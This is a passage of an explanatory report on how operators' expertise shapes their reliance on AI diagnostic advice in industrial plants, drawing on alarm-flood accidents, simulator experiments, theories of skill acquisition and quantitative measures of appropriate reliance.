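# How operator expertise shapes reliance on AI advice in industrial diagnosis

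## Industrial fault diagnosis and the tools that advise on it

Industrial fault diagnosis means finding out why a machine or production process has stopped behaving as it should. In refineries, power stations and factories, operators do this work. They include control-room staff and the technicians and inspectors who go out to the equipment. Several large vendors now sell them AI advisory tools, which suggest a diagnosis or next step and leave the decision to a person. The suggestions are sometimes wrong, and operators differ in their ability to notice. A technician with twenty years on the same pumps and a trainee in their first month can have very different grounds for believing the same suggestion. Researchers have studied how that difference affects the way people use the advice, but mostly with students, simulators and doctors, and much less often with working operators.

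### What an operator does when equipment misbehaves

Automatic controllers usually hold a plant's temperatures, pressures and flows near their set values while the operator watches. When something drifts beyond what the controllers can correct, the operator has to notice the drift, find its cause from measurements that are incomplete and may contradict one another, decide whether and how to correct it, and shut the plant down only if no correction will keep it within its limits (Alhazmi, 2026, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*).

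To diagnose a fault, an operator who sees a wrong reading thinks of two or three possible causes and looks for evidence to distinguish them, such as another gauge, the maintenance log, or a report from a colleague sent to look at a valve. The operator then acts, usually by following a written procedure, and starts the search again if the reading stays wrong. *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management* (Ung, 2025), a doctoral thesis in industrial engineering, describes the same loop as detection, diagnosis and recovery, and divides diagnosis into working out which component is responsible and what is wrong with it.

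A symptom is anything the operator can observe, such as a reading, a noise or an alarm. Ung defines a fault as an unacceptable deviation of a process variable from its normal state, but the fault in the thesis's worked example is a blocked valve. Defining a fault as a physical problem like the valve is more useful for diagnosis because it identifies what a crew has to fix. The root cause is the fault that produces the symptoms the operator observes.

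An alarm is much simpler than a diagnosis. It goes off when one measured variable crosses a limit that an engineer set in advance, whatever the reason. A blocked valve, for example, makes fluid back up behind it, which sets off a high-pressure alarm. Pressure and flow both drop beyond the blockage, which sets off two more alarms, and a low-temperature alarm may follow if the flow was carrying heat. One fault can therefore set off four alarms, none of which identifies the valve. The UK safety regulator, HSE, advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response. When one fault sets off many alarms, most of those responses address its consequences rather than its cause.

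Engineers speak of an alarm flood when an operator receives more than about ten alarms in ten minutes. The International Society of Automation (ISA) puts the most an operator can manage over a sustained period at about 12 an hour. In July 1994, a lightning strike upset the process at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and for several hours alarms arrived every two or three seconds. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with in the last 11 minutes, while liquid built up unnoticed in a vessel that finally overfilled and led to an explosion. The regulator, HSE, records in its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it open. HSE also found that the control-room screens gave no proper overview of the process. The operators had plenty of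 information that something was wrong but needed help getting from the symptoms to the cause.

### What advisory tools take in and what they put out

The oldest type of advisory tool is the rule-based expert system. Engineers write rules that specify which combinations of readings indicate which condition. The software compares current readings and alarms with those rules and displays the matching condition, often with the procedure for handling it. Anyone who can read the rule can check the result, but the system can't identify a condition that no rule covers.

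Rules can also keep a plant safe without identifying the fault. In simulations, Alhazmi compared a scripted rule table with a large reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Both kept the plant within its limits in all 15 safety-critical episodes. The reasoning model also picked the true fault from a list of twelve in all 15, where an episode counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses during it was right. The rule table picked the true fault in only 2, but it was built to react to alarm limits, not to diagnose, so this result doesn't show how well a carefully built expert system would do.

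Developers train a classifier on past episodes whose causes are known. It takes a stretch of sensor data, such as a few seconds of vibration or an hour of temperatures and flows, and assigns it a label from a fixed list of faults, usually with a percentage attached. Ung reviews a classifier that matched alarm floods on an offshore oil and gas plant to earlier floods with an average accuracy of 92.2%, but notes that this kind of classifier cannot recognise a flood unlike any in its history. Anomaly detectors learn only what normal operation looks like, so they can flag a departure from it whether or not it has been seen before. The operator then has to work out what the departure is.

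Assistants built on large language models take in text, or anything other software can turn into text. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) lists material that can go into one prompt, such as a classifier's output, a summary of sensor readings, an alarm, a maintenance record, a passage from a manual or a technician's note. The assistant then produces a ranked explanation or a recommended inspection in ordinary sentences. The language model adds a layer above the classifier without replacing it, and this does not guarantee a better answer. On simulated plant data, Kim's combination was right 77% of the time and the classifier alone 83%. Operators also may not be able to tell from a fluent paragraph whether the diagnosis came from a rule, a classifier or the language model itself.

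### What is on sale in 2026

Commercial products mix these approaches. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, launched in March 2026, runs on the company's own control system and uses language models to analyse a site's historical data alongside live readings and warn operators of developing problems. Honeywell (2026) reports that in pilots with companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. According to an earlier report in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the assistant had forecast five potential events at a TotalEnergies site in Port Arthur, on average 12 minutes ahead. Five events is a small sample for an average, and Honeywell's launch statement gives no count of false warnings, the figure an operator would most want before acting on a warning.

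A second Honeywell product, Experion Cognition, is a clearer example of this mixture. The version previewed in June has one software agent that follows fixed rules, another that uses machine learning to look for anomalies, and a third that looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted. A small language model turns written procedures into work instructions. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), the plant's experts verify every situation before operators can see it, because Honeywell does not want a language model improvising in a hazardous plant.

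Austin-based ControlRooms launched its "Agentic Troubleshooting System" in September. One agent monitors thousands of instruments for abnormal behaviour. Another uses engineering documents and operating procedures to suggest responses, and two more record operators' observations and write the summary for the next shift. In its announcement, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (Chemical Online), the company claims more than 30 plants and says the system can deliver value within 28 days. Emerson sells comparable agents for power and water plants and says they act only with human approval (Emerson, 2026). According to its product sheet, *Ovation Root Cause Agent* (Emerson, 2026), one of them "distinguishes the initiating driver from downstream symptoms", which the operators at Milford Haven could not do. Neither company published a rate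 of wrong diagnoses with its launch material.

To sell their tools, Honeywell and ControlRooms both point to veteran operators who are retiring and taking their knowledge with them. Honeywell says about 40% of the industrial workforce will retire within a decade. So the plants with the strongest reason to buy an advisory tool have the fewest people left who could tell when it is wrong.

### A worked case: the misaligned pump

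In a hypothetical case, a motor drives a cooling-water pump through a coupling that joins their shafts. Over a week, the vibration at the pump rises by half. A classifier analyses the signal, and the technician's screen shows "bearing fault, 85%".

The root cause is misalignment, not the bearing. Ten days earlier a crew replaced the motor and left its shaft slightly out of line with the pump's, so the coupling flexes at every turn and shakes both machines. The misalignment also puts extra load on the bearing, so a technician who opened the pump might well find some wear there that made the wrong diagnosis plausible. Evidence of misalignment is available without touching the pump. The maintenance log shows the new motor, and the vibration is strongest at twice the speed of rotation and along the line of the shaft. That pattern is typical of misalignment, whereas a damaged bearing usually shows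 up at higher frequencies. But someone has to look for this evidence and know what the pattern means. Even if the 85% is accurate, the cause is something else in 15 of every 100 such messages, including this one.

The technician can accept the advice and order a bearing. They can check it by opening the log and the vibration spectrum, or by stopping the pump and measuring the alignment. They can override it, acting on a different diagnosis after weighing the advice, or ignore it and carry on without considering it. Researchers call it reliance when the advice determines the decision.

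If a technician accepts a mistaken diagnosis of bearing failure, the pump is stopped and a crew spends an afternoon fitting a new bearing. The vibration returns on restart, and the new bearing wears out within weeks or months. If the bearing really is failing but the technician remembers a false warning from the month before and overrides the message, the bearing seizes and the pump stops without notice. If there is no spare, the plant loses cooling. Honeywell puts the cost of a single unplanned outage at up to $2 million or more. Always choosing the cautious option does not solve the problem, because a needless shutdown loses production and requires the plant to stop and restart, which is when process-safety incidents concentrate, as Alhazmi notes.

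When there is time, the obvious solution is to check the advice. The technician with the pump has days to do this, but the operators at Milford Haven had a new alarm every few seconds. Operators who receive advice during an alarm flood like that may be unable to check it before acting.

### The simulated plant and the hidden person

Experimenters cannot cause faults in a working refinery to study how its operators respond, so many use the Tennessee Eastman Process, a computer model of a chemical plant. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) presented it as a test problem for control engineers. Comyns describes it as a theoretical exercise based on a proprietary process, so no plant exactly like it exists. In the model, four gases react to form two liquid products and give off heat. The plant has 41 measurements, 12 adjustable valves and five main units: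 a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which cleans the product. It is unstable and will not stay within its limits without automatic control.

The simulator comes with 20 preset faults. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), a paper on a fault-detection model, lists them, from sudden changes in cooling-water temperature to sticking valves, with the last three marked "unknown". Unlike in a real plant, the experimenter chooses the fault, so the right diagnosis is never in dispute and every participant can face the same emergency.

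The original program had no alarms and no screens suitable for operators. Ung and colleagues added both, taking alarm limits from a published dataset and laying out the displays by industry guidelines, and released the result as free software called PER4Mance. Ung found that only two of the 20 faults cause an alarm flood. One, a loss of the gas A supply, sets off 27 alarms, but the first is for low flow of A, so Ung classes the fault as easy. The other, a shift in the ratio between gases A and C, sets off only 15 alarms, but none points clearly to the source, so Ung classes it as difficult.

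Both floods run at about 18 alarms per ten minutes, compared with a rate of about 250 in the last minutes at Milford Haven. The participants were chemical engineering students, 20 in each of two experiments, and those in the second had watched a training video two days before. They knew some chemistry but had no experience with the plant. The findings therefore apply best to newcomers under moderate pressure, and only with caution to experienced control-room staff.

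The advisory tool in these experiments was also simulated. Ung used the Wizard of Oz method, in which participants believe they are using an automatic system while a member of the research team controls what it displays. Building a working classifier would have taken too much time and money, and the method also let the researcher decide exactly when the tool would be wrong. In the second experiment, every participant received one correct and one incorrect diagnosis. The alarms and readings were the same whichever diagnosis appeared, so a participant who studied them could find the true fault.

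To make the pretence convincing, a first diagnosis appeared after three alarms and changed after six and nine, and the final one came after twelve. The screen usually showed two or three candidate faults with percentages that added up to 100; a lone candidate always got 90%. A button next to each fault highlighted the alarms that belonged to it. The researchers made up the percentages, so they did not indicate how likely a diagnosis was to be right. The experiments can therefore show how people react to a confidence percentage on a screen, but not whether they would learn to use one that reflected the tool's accuracy. Participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the tool, because it was wrong half the time and an experiment lasted only two emergencies.

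## How diagnostic skill develops and how it works

Someone who has handled only two emergencies in a simulator is still a beginner at diagnosis, however much chemistry they know. Several theories describe how beginners become skilled at diagnosing faults, but they disagree about how much skilled people reason through a fault and how much they simply recognise it. The disagreement matters for advisory tools because a person who doesn't stop to reason about a fault may not stop to reason about advice either.

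### From novice to master

The best-known theory comes from the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, who set it out in a 1980 report funded by the US Air Force. They argued that beginners work from rules and gradually come to rely on remembered situations instead as they gain skill. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates this progression with examples from driving and chess, but the stages transfer fairly easily to diagnosing a misaligned pump.

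A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience. A learner driver, for example, shifts to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. At the pump, the novice reads the vibration level, finds it above the limit on the inspection sheet and does what the sheet prescribes. The message on the screen is another such feature, because recognising the words "bearing fault" takes no skill. If the plant's rule is to order a bearing whenever the tool reports a bearing fault, the novice orders one. The novice doesn't check the maintenance log, because the rule doesn't mention it.

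After enough real cases, an advanced beginner starts to recognise things that no list of features captures, such as the sound of an engine under strain. Instructors can then teach with maxims like "shift down when the motor sounds like it is straining", which are useless to anyone who doesn't know the sound. An advanced beginner who has stood next to a few failing bearings may notice that this pump lacks their harsh, grinding noise, but if they have never come across a misaligned shaft, they have no other explanation to put in place of the tool's.

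Competence begins when the learner recognises more things than they can attend to. They cope by choosing a plan, or perspective, which determines what matters and what they can ignore. A competent technician at the pump could consider the vibration spectrum, the bearing temperature, the maintenance log and last month's readings. If they decide to look for a worn part, they will study the high frequencies in the spectrum and have little reason to open the log, but if they suspect bad workmanship, they will open it straight away. No rule covers this choice in every case, so the learner feels responsible for it, and Dreyfus writes that mistakes at this stage "are felt in the pit of the stomach". He thinks this discomfort is necessary. Patricia Benner, who studied student nurses at each stage, found that those who avoided emotional involvement stopped developing and eventually burned out.

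A proficient technician notices the new motor almost at once, because they have seen other machines start shaking after a motor change. They still have to weigh stopping the pump today against waiting for a planned stop, and they use rules to decide, such as the vibration level at which the manufacturer advises a shutdown.

An expert sees the right action along with the problem. Dreyfus attributes this to experience with many cases, which lets experts distinguish situations that look alike to other people but need different responses. For example, a bent shaft or a loose mounting can produce vibration that resembles misalignment, but an expert technician knows which fault a pump's behaviour suggests and goes straight to the right measurement.

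The Dreyfus brothers have changed their minds about what comes after expertise. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) called the final stage mastery, meaning moments when experts are so absorbed that they stop monitoring their own performance. The 2004 article leaves mastery out. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe mastery as a sixth stage, in which highly motivated experts experiment deliberately to widen their repertoire and adapt to new technology. At the pump, a master might ask why the crew left the shafts misaligned and introduce an alignment check after every motor change. They might also run the classifier on recordings from pumps known to be misaligned, to see how often it labels the misalignment a bearing fault.

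The evidence for the Dreyfus brothers' five stages of skill is mostly descriptive. They drew on an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, a study of how chess players see the board, interviews with pilots, and flying manuals. They distrusted laboratory experiments because these remove the familiar surroundings that skilled people depend on. In one experiment they cite, 24 people tried the same logic puzzle in two forms. Twenty-two solved it when it concerned sealed letters and stamps, and seven solved it when it used arbitrary symbols. This is good evidence that familiar material helps people reason, but it doesn't show that skill develops in five steps. The stages are best treated as a way to describe technicians, not as a measured sequence that every technician passes through.

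### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø research establishment, began studying diagnosis because reviews of plant failures kept showing that operators had misidentified the state of their plant. He wanted to know why trained people made this mistake. His research took place in control rooms and repair workshops, so it is closer to the work of industrial operators than anything in the Dreyfus papers.

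In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen divided behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when a fitter tightens the bolts on a coupling. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule, which a person may have learned from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits. The person must then spell out the goal, think through how the system works and test possible plans, in their head or by trial and error.

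A technician can treat the same reading as a sign, which triggers a familiar action, or as a symbol, which they use to reason about what is going on inside the machine. A technician who responds to "bearing fault, 85%" by ordering a bearing is treating the message as a sign. Vibration at twice the speed of rotation is a symbol if the technician asks what could push a shaft twice in every turn and thinks of the coupling. Signs are quick and usually reliable, but technicians cannot use them to work out what an unfamiliar fault will do next.

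Rasmussen illustrates the difference with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but one gauge showed a high water level. Frederick, an operator, told Congress that he had interpreted the gauge through the emergency procedure and concluded that there was too much water. The procedure covered only the accidents that the designers had anticipated. His colleague Faust testified that the crew were still trying to find the right procedure among several. They had treated a symbol as a sign, looking for an existing rule when nobody had written one for what was happening.

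Even a technician with twenty years on the same pumps may use all three of Rasmussen's kinds of behaviour in an afternoon, switching to slow, deliberate reasoning when a fault is new. Much of the skill of experienced people lies in rarely needing to reason this way. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) builds on recordings of operators thinking aloud while they started up power stations. The operators seldom mentioned numbers. They talked about the state of the plant and the next task, and seemed simply to know where to look, which Rasmussen called "process feel". Rasmussen admits that thinking aloud is a poor way to study it, because people can't put into words what they do automatically.

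A novice has to notice that something needs attention, gather observations, identify the state of the plant, work out the consequences, choose a goal, and plan and carry out the actions. Skilled operators jump from an early step to a late one, and reason through the steps in between only if something seems uncertain or ambiguous. An advisory tool lets everyone make a similar jump. The advice "Replace the bearing" takes a technician from the alert to the action, even one who has never learned the steps it skips.

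### Two ways to look for a fault

Rasmussen also distinguished two ways of searching for a fault. In a symptomatic search, as Venkatasubramanian (2003) defines it, a person uses the symptoms to direct the search to the fault's location. The simplest form is to compare the symptoms with known patterns. In a topographic search, a person works through the system's structure and compares each part's behavior with its healthy behavior.

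In a symptomatic search at the pump, the technician recognises the vibration pattern as typical of misalignment. In a topographic search, the technician starts at the motor and takes a reading at each bearing housing through to the far end of the pump. If the readings are furthest from normal on both sides of the coupling, the technician can tell to look there, even without having seen misalignment before.

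A symptomatic search is fast but, like a classifier, finds only faults whose patterns are already known. A topographic search requires only knowledge of the system and its normal readings, so it can locate a fault that nobody has seen before, but it takes time and access to the equipment. The operators at Milford Haven could hardly have checked their refinery unit by unit during the alarm flood.

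Working technicians don't necessarily choose the better method. Rasmussen and a colleague analysed 40 recordings of electronics technicians finding faults in a workshop. The technicians mostly followed the signal from point to point, quickly judging each reading on its own. They kept to this routine even when a little thought about the evidence they already had would have found the fault sooner. But when measurements were unpleasant or risky to take, they reasoned carefully about how the system worked. These were real technicians doing their own job, which is rare in this literature, but a circuit on a bench is safer and easier to measure than a running pump.

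### Recognising a situation and testing it

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made at real fires. Most had considered only one option, though Klein had expected them to compare at least two. Klein's explanation, called recognition-primed decision making, is that a commander recognises a situation as typical of a kind they have met before. This brings to mind a sensible goal, cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and an action that usually works. The commander then imagines carrying out the action, and does it if it works in imagination. Otherwise they adjust it or move on to the next action that comes to mind.

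Expectations let people discover that they have misread a situation. A technician who recognises a bearing that is about to fail will expect high-frequency vibration, and probably heat. If the housing is cool, something is wrong with the diagnosis. Control-room operators behave similarly. According to *Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981), a skilled operator has firm expectations about the plant and, instead of first collecting all the information, looks only for signs that would confirm or disprove them, "and only when he has doubts". Judging the state of the plant from one or two convenient indications is usually efficient, but Rasmussen and Lind call it disastrous when a fault changes how the plant behaves.

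Klein's fire commanders were experienced professionals in dangerous, fast-moving situations, so they resemble control-room operators more than chess players do. But the method relied on their memories of past incidents, and people who remember considering only one option may have forgotten rejecting others. Operators also can't see inside a reactor the way commanders can see a fire.

### Do experts analyse?

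Klein's commanders imagine an action before they take it, which is a kind of analysis. The Dreyfus model has little room for this in ordinary work, and Stuart Dreyfus ends his 2004 article by asserting that an expert normally "does not even think". The most striking evidence is a chess experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus argues that the chess must have come from intuition because arithmetic was occupying Kaplan's analytical mind. That is reasonable for fast chess, but the experiment tested only one player and doesn't show that analysis adds nothing when an expert has more time, as the technician at the pump does.

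Gobet (2017) accepts that experts rely on recognition but thinks they also search. *Three Views on Expertise* describes a theory that he and his colleagues have built into computer programs. Experts store familiar patterns as chunks. Chunks they meet often grow into templates, which have open slots for details that vary from case to case, and practice links chunks and templates to actions. A technician might have a template for "machine shaking after maintenance", with slots for the part that changed and the date, linked to the action "look at the coupling". This part of the theory explains intuition. Experts then look ahead from the options that their patterns suggest. They must be selective, because people can attend to only one thing at a time, hold about four items in visual short-term memory and examine perhaps ten chess positions a minute. Novices have the same limits but know fewer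 patterns from which to start their search.

Gobet (2018) wrote that the Dreyfus brothers believed experts don't search or think analytically, and that chess research had refuted them. He cited Adriaan de Groot, who had asked strong players to think aloud as they chose a move and found that all of them looked ahead. In reply, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, called this a caricature. The brothers' 1986 book says that experts don't solve problems "when things are proceeding normally", and has a section on how experts deliberate when they are unsure. Dreyfus and Rousse add that looking ahead works in chess because an imagined position is as complete as the one on the board, which isn't true in most other skills. In a chemical plant, for example, nobody can picture every temperature and flow ten minutes from now.

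Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answered that the book contradicts itself, because it says in one place that an expert's deliberation needs no calculation and describes chess masters calculating in another. He also pointed out that one of de Groot's positions was quite ordinary, and the players searched anyway. Gobet has the better evidence on that last point, but he is less convincing on what the brothers believed about unusual situations. The passage he quotes from the 2004 article, read in full, accepts that calculation accurately describes "the expert facing an unfamiliar situation".

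Gobet and Dreyfus both expect an expert to analyse an unfamiliar plant fault, but they disagree about familiar faults, which make up most of a technician's work. If Gobet is right, an expert looking at a common fault may still be weighing evidence and can take advice into account, whereas on Dreyfus's view the expert has already acted and the advice comes too late.

A second dispute is about how people become experts. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experience improves almost everyone at first, but that only some professionals go on improving. He attributed this difference to deliberate practice, which is effortful training aimed at a specific weakness, with feedback on each attempt. The traditional explanation, which he rejected, was that the others had reached the limit of their talent. Repairing pumps for twenty years is not in itself deliberate practice. A technician could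 practise deliberately by diagnosing old vibration recordings without seeing what the repair crew later found, and then checking each diagnosis against those findings.

Rousse and Scapini reply that the two views are compatible, because experts who want to keep learning deliberately return to effortful work. This is a fair point, but the two approaches would still give different advice to a technician who ordered the wrong bearing. Ericsson's would have them find the error and train on it, whereas Dreyfus's would have them replay the case in their mind and absorb it without analysing it. Dreyfus offers no comparison to show that this works better. Both sides agree that years of experience alone do not make someone an expert, and researchers have begun to measure experience and expertise separately on bearing faults.

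### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting its mistakes. They tried to settle their differences in a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), and found that they mostly agreed. Intuitive judgement deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and when the person has been able to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also warn that a person's confidence in a hunch is a poor guide to whether it is right, and that a professional can have sound intuitions about one part of the job and bad ones about another.

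Plant faults generally meet the first condition. A misaligned shaft shakes a pump in much the same way every time because the physics doesn't change. Some faults are harder to identify from their alarms, such as the gas-ratio fault in Ung's experiments, but an engineer could still trace that fault's alarms to physical causes.

Operators get few chances to learn to recognize serious faults. Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position, but no operator sees that many process upsets. An operator may see a particular serious fault once in a career or never, and automatic control makes upsets even rarer. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore support trusting a technician's intuition about worn bearings, which fail often, but not about a runaway reaction.

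Feedback can also be misleading, even for common faults. The technician who diagnoses the pump may be off shift when the vibration returns. A crew that opens the pump may take some wear on the bearing as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. If they replace a healthy bearing as a precaution and the vibration had a temporary cause, the pump runs smoothly afterwards and everyone wrongly concludes that the bearing was at fault. Simulator training solves part of the problem, because the instructor knows the fault and can reveal it straight away. However, it covers only the faults that someone thought to include. The Three Mile Island operators' procedures were limited in the same way.

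### What the theories predict about advice

Although these theories were not developed to describe people taking advice from a machine, they imply predictions about which operators will check the advice, which can only obey it and which won't look at it. Experiments with operators could show which predictions are right.

In the Dreyfus model, novices can only follow the AI's advice, because their training has taught them to and they have no grounds of their own for doubting it. Advanced beginners may sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. Competent technicians are the first who can check the advice properly, because they know which evidence bears on which explanation and are used to choosing between explanations deliberately. But choosing a perspective is most stressful at this stage, and a tool that supplies one removes the stress. The model therefore predicts that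 competent technicians will be able to check the advice but will be tempted not to. Dreyfus and Dreyfus warned in 1980 that sophisticated training aids might improve a learner's performance at one stage but keep them from reaching the next.

On the same model, experts will immediately notice wrong advice about a familiar fault if they read it, but they may not read it. Rousse and Scapini describe a construction project manager with fifteen years' experience who watched a language model draft a response to a coordination problem in seconds and refused to use it, saying "That's not my voice." This is a single case from a consulting engagement, and the manager objected to the style of a message, not to a diagnosis. But it shows how an expert can reject a tool's output without asking whether it is correct. Rousse and Scapini argue that evaluating AI output requires deliberate judgement, even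 from people who normally work by intuition, so an expert who treats the tool's advice as another familiar situation is using the wrong ability. They propose that novices learn this judgement by using AI under human mentors.

Rasmussen's work implies that whether operators question the advice depends more on the fault than on their experience. When the fault is common and the message is plausible, veterans as well as trainees will treat the advice as a sign and act on it, because nothing seems ambiguous enough to make them stop. An experienced technician would probably accept a wrong diagnosis of "bearing fault", for example, since bearings do fail often. An implausible message should get much more scrutiny. Rasmussen and Lind add that if the computer represents the plant differently from the operator, an operator who checks the advice has to work out what the computer has done as well as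 what the plant is doing.

Klein's model implies that people who size up a situation before seeing advice have expectations to compare it with, while those who see the advice first start with a single option and naturally go on to imagine whether it would work. Replacing the bearing would pass that test because it is practical. Technicians should therefore reject more wrong advice if they see the AI's diagnosis only after recording their own, and the effect should be larger for experienced technicians, who have more expectations to draw on.

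According to Gobet's theory, time to think should help experts more than novices, because experts know where to search. In an alarm flood, neither has time to search and both must rely on recognizing patterns, so experts should keep their advantage on faults they have seen before and lose most of it on faults they haven't. If Ericsson is right, years of service will poorly predict who catches a wrong diagnosis, and practice with feedback will predict it much better.

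Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that an experienced operator will be right to override a tool on common faults and often wrong to do so on rare ones, while feeling equally sure in both cases. A classifier also has the fewest past examples of rare faults to learn from, so the operator and the tool may both be weakest on them. Pattern matching would then be of little use to either, and someone who knows how the plant's parts connect and has time to trace the fault through them should do better, even if that person is a recently trained engineer with little operating experience.

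## What reliance is and when it becomes excessive

To find out who relies too much on AI advice, researchers have to define reliance and decide when it becomes excessive. A technician who orders a bearing after an AI tool shows "bearing fault, 85%" may have relied on the tool or may have already reached the same diagnosis.

### Trust, agreement and reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, in which the advice determines the decision, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a tool shape trust, and trust shapes intentions, but people act on those intentions only if circumstances allow. An operator in an alarm flood may trust a diagnostic screen but have no time to open it. People can also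 rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. A trainee alone on a night shift might rely on a diagnostic tool for the same reason.

People's stated reliance is therefore a weak guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some industrial research measures only stated reliance. For example, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a language-model assistant for industrial tasks, measures how willing participants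 said they were to rely on the system for later decisions. That could help a plant predict whether staff will welcome a tool, but not whether they will notice a wrong diagnosis.

Some agreement between a technician and an AI tool is coincidence. Suppose a technician diagnoses 90% of faults correctly without ever opening the tool, which is right 85% of the time. If the technician's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, both are right in 76.5% of cases, so they agree at least that often without any reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the tool's recommendation when it differs from their own.

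Other researchers measure the switch fraction, which is how often people switch from their first answer to the advice, or the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it. If a technician expects a bearing to last ten weeks, reads a forecast of four and settles on seven, the weight is one half. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of these measures, only the weight of advice works for numerical estimates.

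None of them suits free text very well. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 people write customer-support dialogues with a language model. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A technician could do the same in a maintenance report by writing "misaligned shaft, possible bearing fault", and it would be hard to tell whether the tool had determined any of the diagnosis.

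Alarm researchers use "reliance" more narrowly and pair it with "compliance". To them, an operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds and relies by taking no precautions while it is silent. Different evidence justifies each. If a detector never misses a fault but only 40 of its 100 alerts are genuine, the operator should check each alert before acting on it, and has no reason to patrol when there are no alerts. An operator who follows a diagnosis on the screen is complying in the alarm researchers' sense and relying in the broader sense that most AI researchers use.

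### How much the advice is worth

A short calculation shows what a person gains or loses by following advice selectively. Let t be the share of cases in which the tool's advice is right, a the share of right advice that ends in a right decision, and b the share of wrong advice that the user corrects. Then:

accuracy with advice = t·a + (1 − t)·b

To correct wrong advice, the user has to reject the tool's diagnosis and find the true one. If the tool wrongly attributes a pump's vibration to a bearing fault and the technician wrongly blames a loose mounting, the technician has avoided the tool's mistake but has not fixed the vibration.

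The table applies the formula to a tool that is right 85% of the time. The values of a and b are illustrative.

| User | a | b | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 1.00 | 0 | 85% |
| Novice | 0.95 | 0.10 | 82.25% |
| Expert | 0.97 | 0.60 | 91.45% |
| Distrustful expert | 0.80 | 0.70 | 78.5% |

The novice follows 95% of the right advice, which is 85% of all advice, and corrects 10% of the wrong advice, which is the other 15%. This gives an overall accuracy of 80.75% + 1.5% = 82.25%. The distrustful expert corrects more wrong advice than anyone else in the table but has the lowest overall accuracy, because right advice is nearly six times as common as wrong advice. Each 10% of the right advice that a user rejects lowers overall accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

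A selective user does better than one who always follows the tool if t·a + (1 − t)·b is greater than t. Subtracting t·a from both sides and dividing by 1 − t gives:

b > (1 − a) · t / (1 − t)

When a tool's advice is right 85% of the time (t = 0.85), t / (1 − t) is about 5.67. A user who loses 10% of the right advice has to correct about 57% of the wrong advice to break even, and one who loses more than about 17.6% can't break even by correcting all of it. More accurate tools leave less room for such losses. The alarm-flood classifier that Ung reviewed was right 92.2% of the time on average, so a user who lost 10% of its right advice could not make up the loss even by correcting all of its wrong advice.

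People may not correct much wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants corrected 40% of wrong advice given without an explanation and 37.7% of wrong advice given with one. If a tool is right 85% of the time, people who correct that much would do worse than the tool alone once they rejected more than about 7% of its right advice.

It is easy to make people better at rejecting wrong advice at the expense of accepting right advice, or the reverse. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) who took longer over a decision were better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, but they also rejected more right advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a test of three interventions that all reduced over-reliance in at least some configurations but generally failed to improve appropriate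 reliance. If an experiment measures only how much wrong advice people accept, people who are suspicious of all advice can appear to have good judgement.

### Why the first answer matters

As a measure of reliance, a has a flaw: it includes cases in which the user would have been right without the tool. Schemmer and colleagues remove these by asking people to decide alone, then showing them the advice and letting them decide again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the advice merely confirms the first answer, and the researchers leave these out. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

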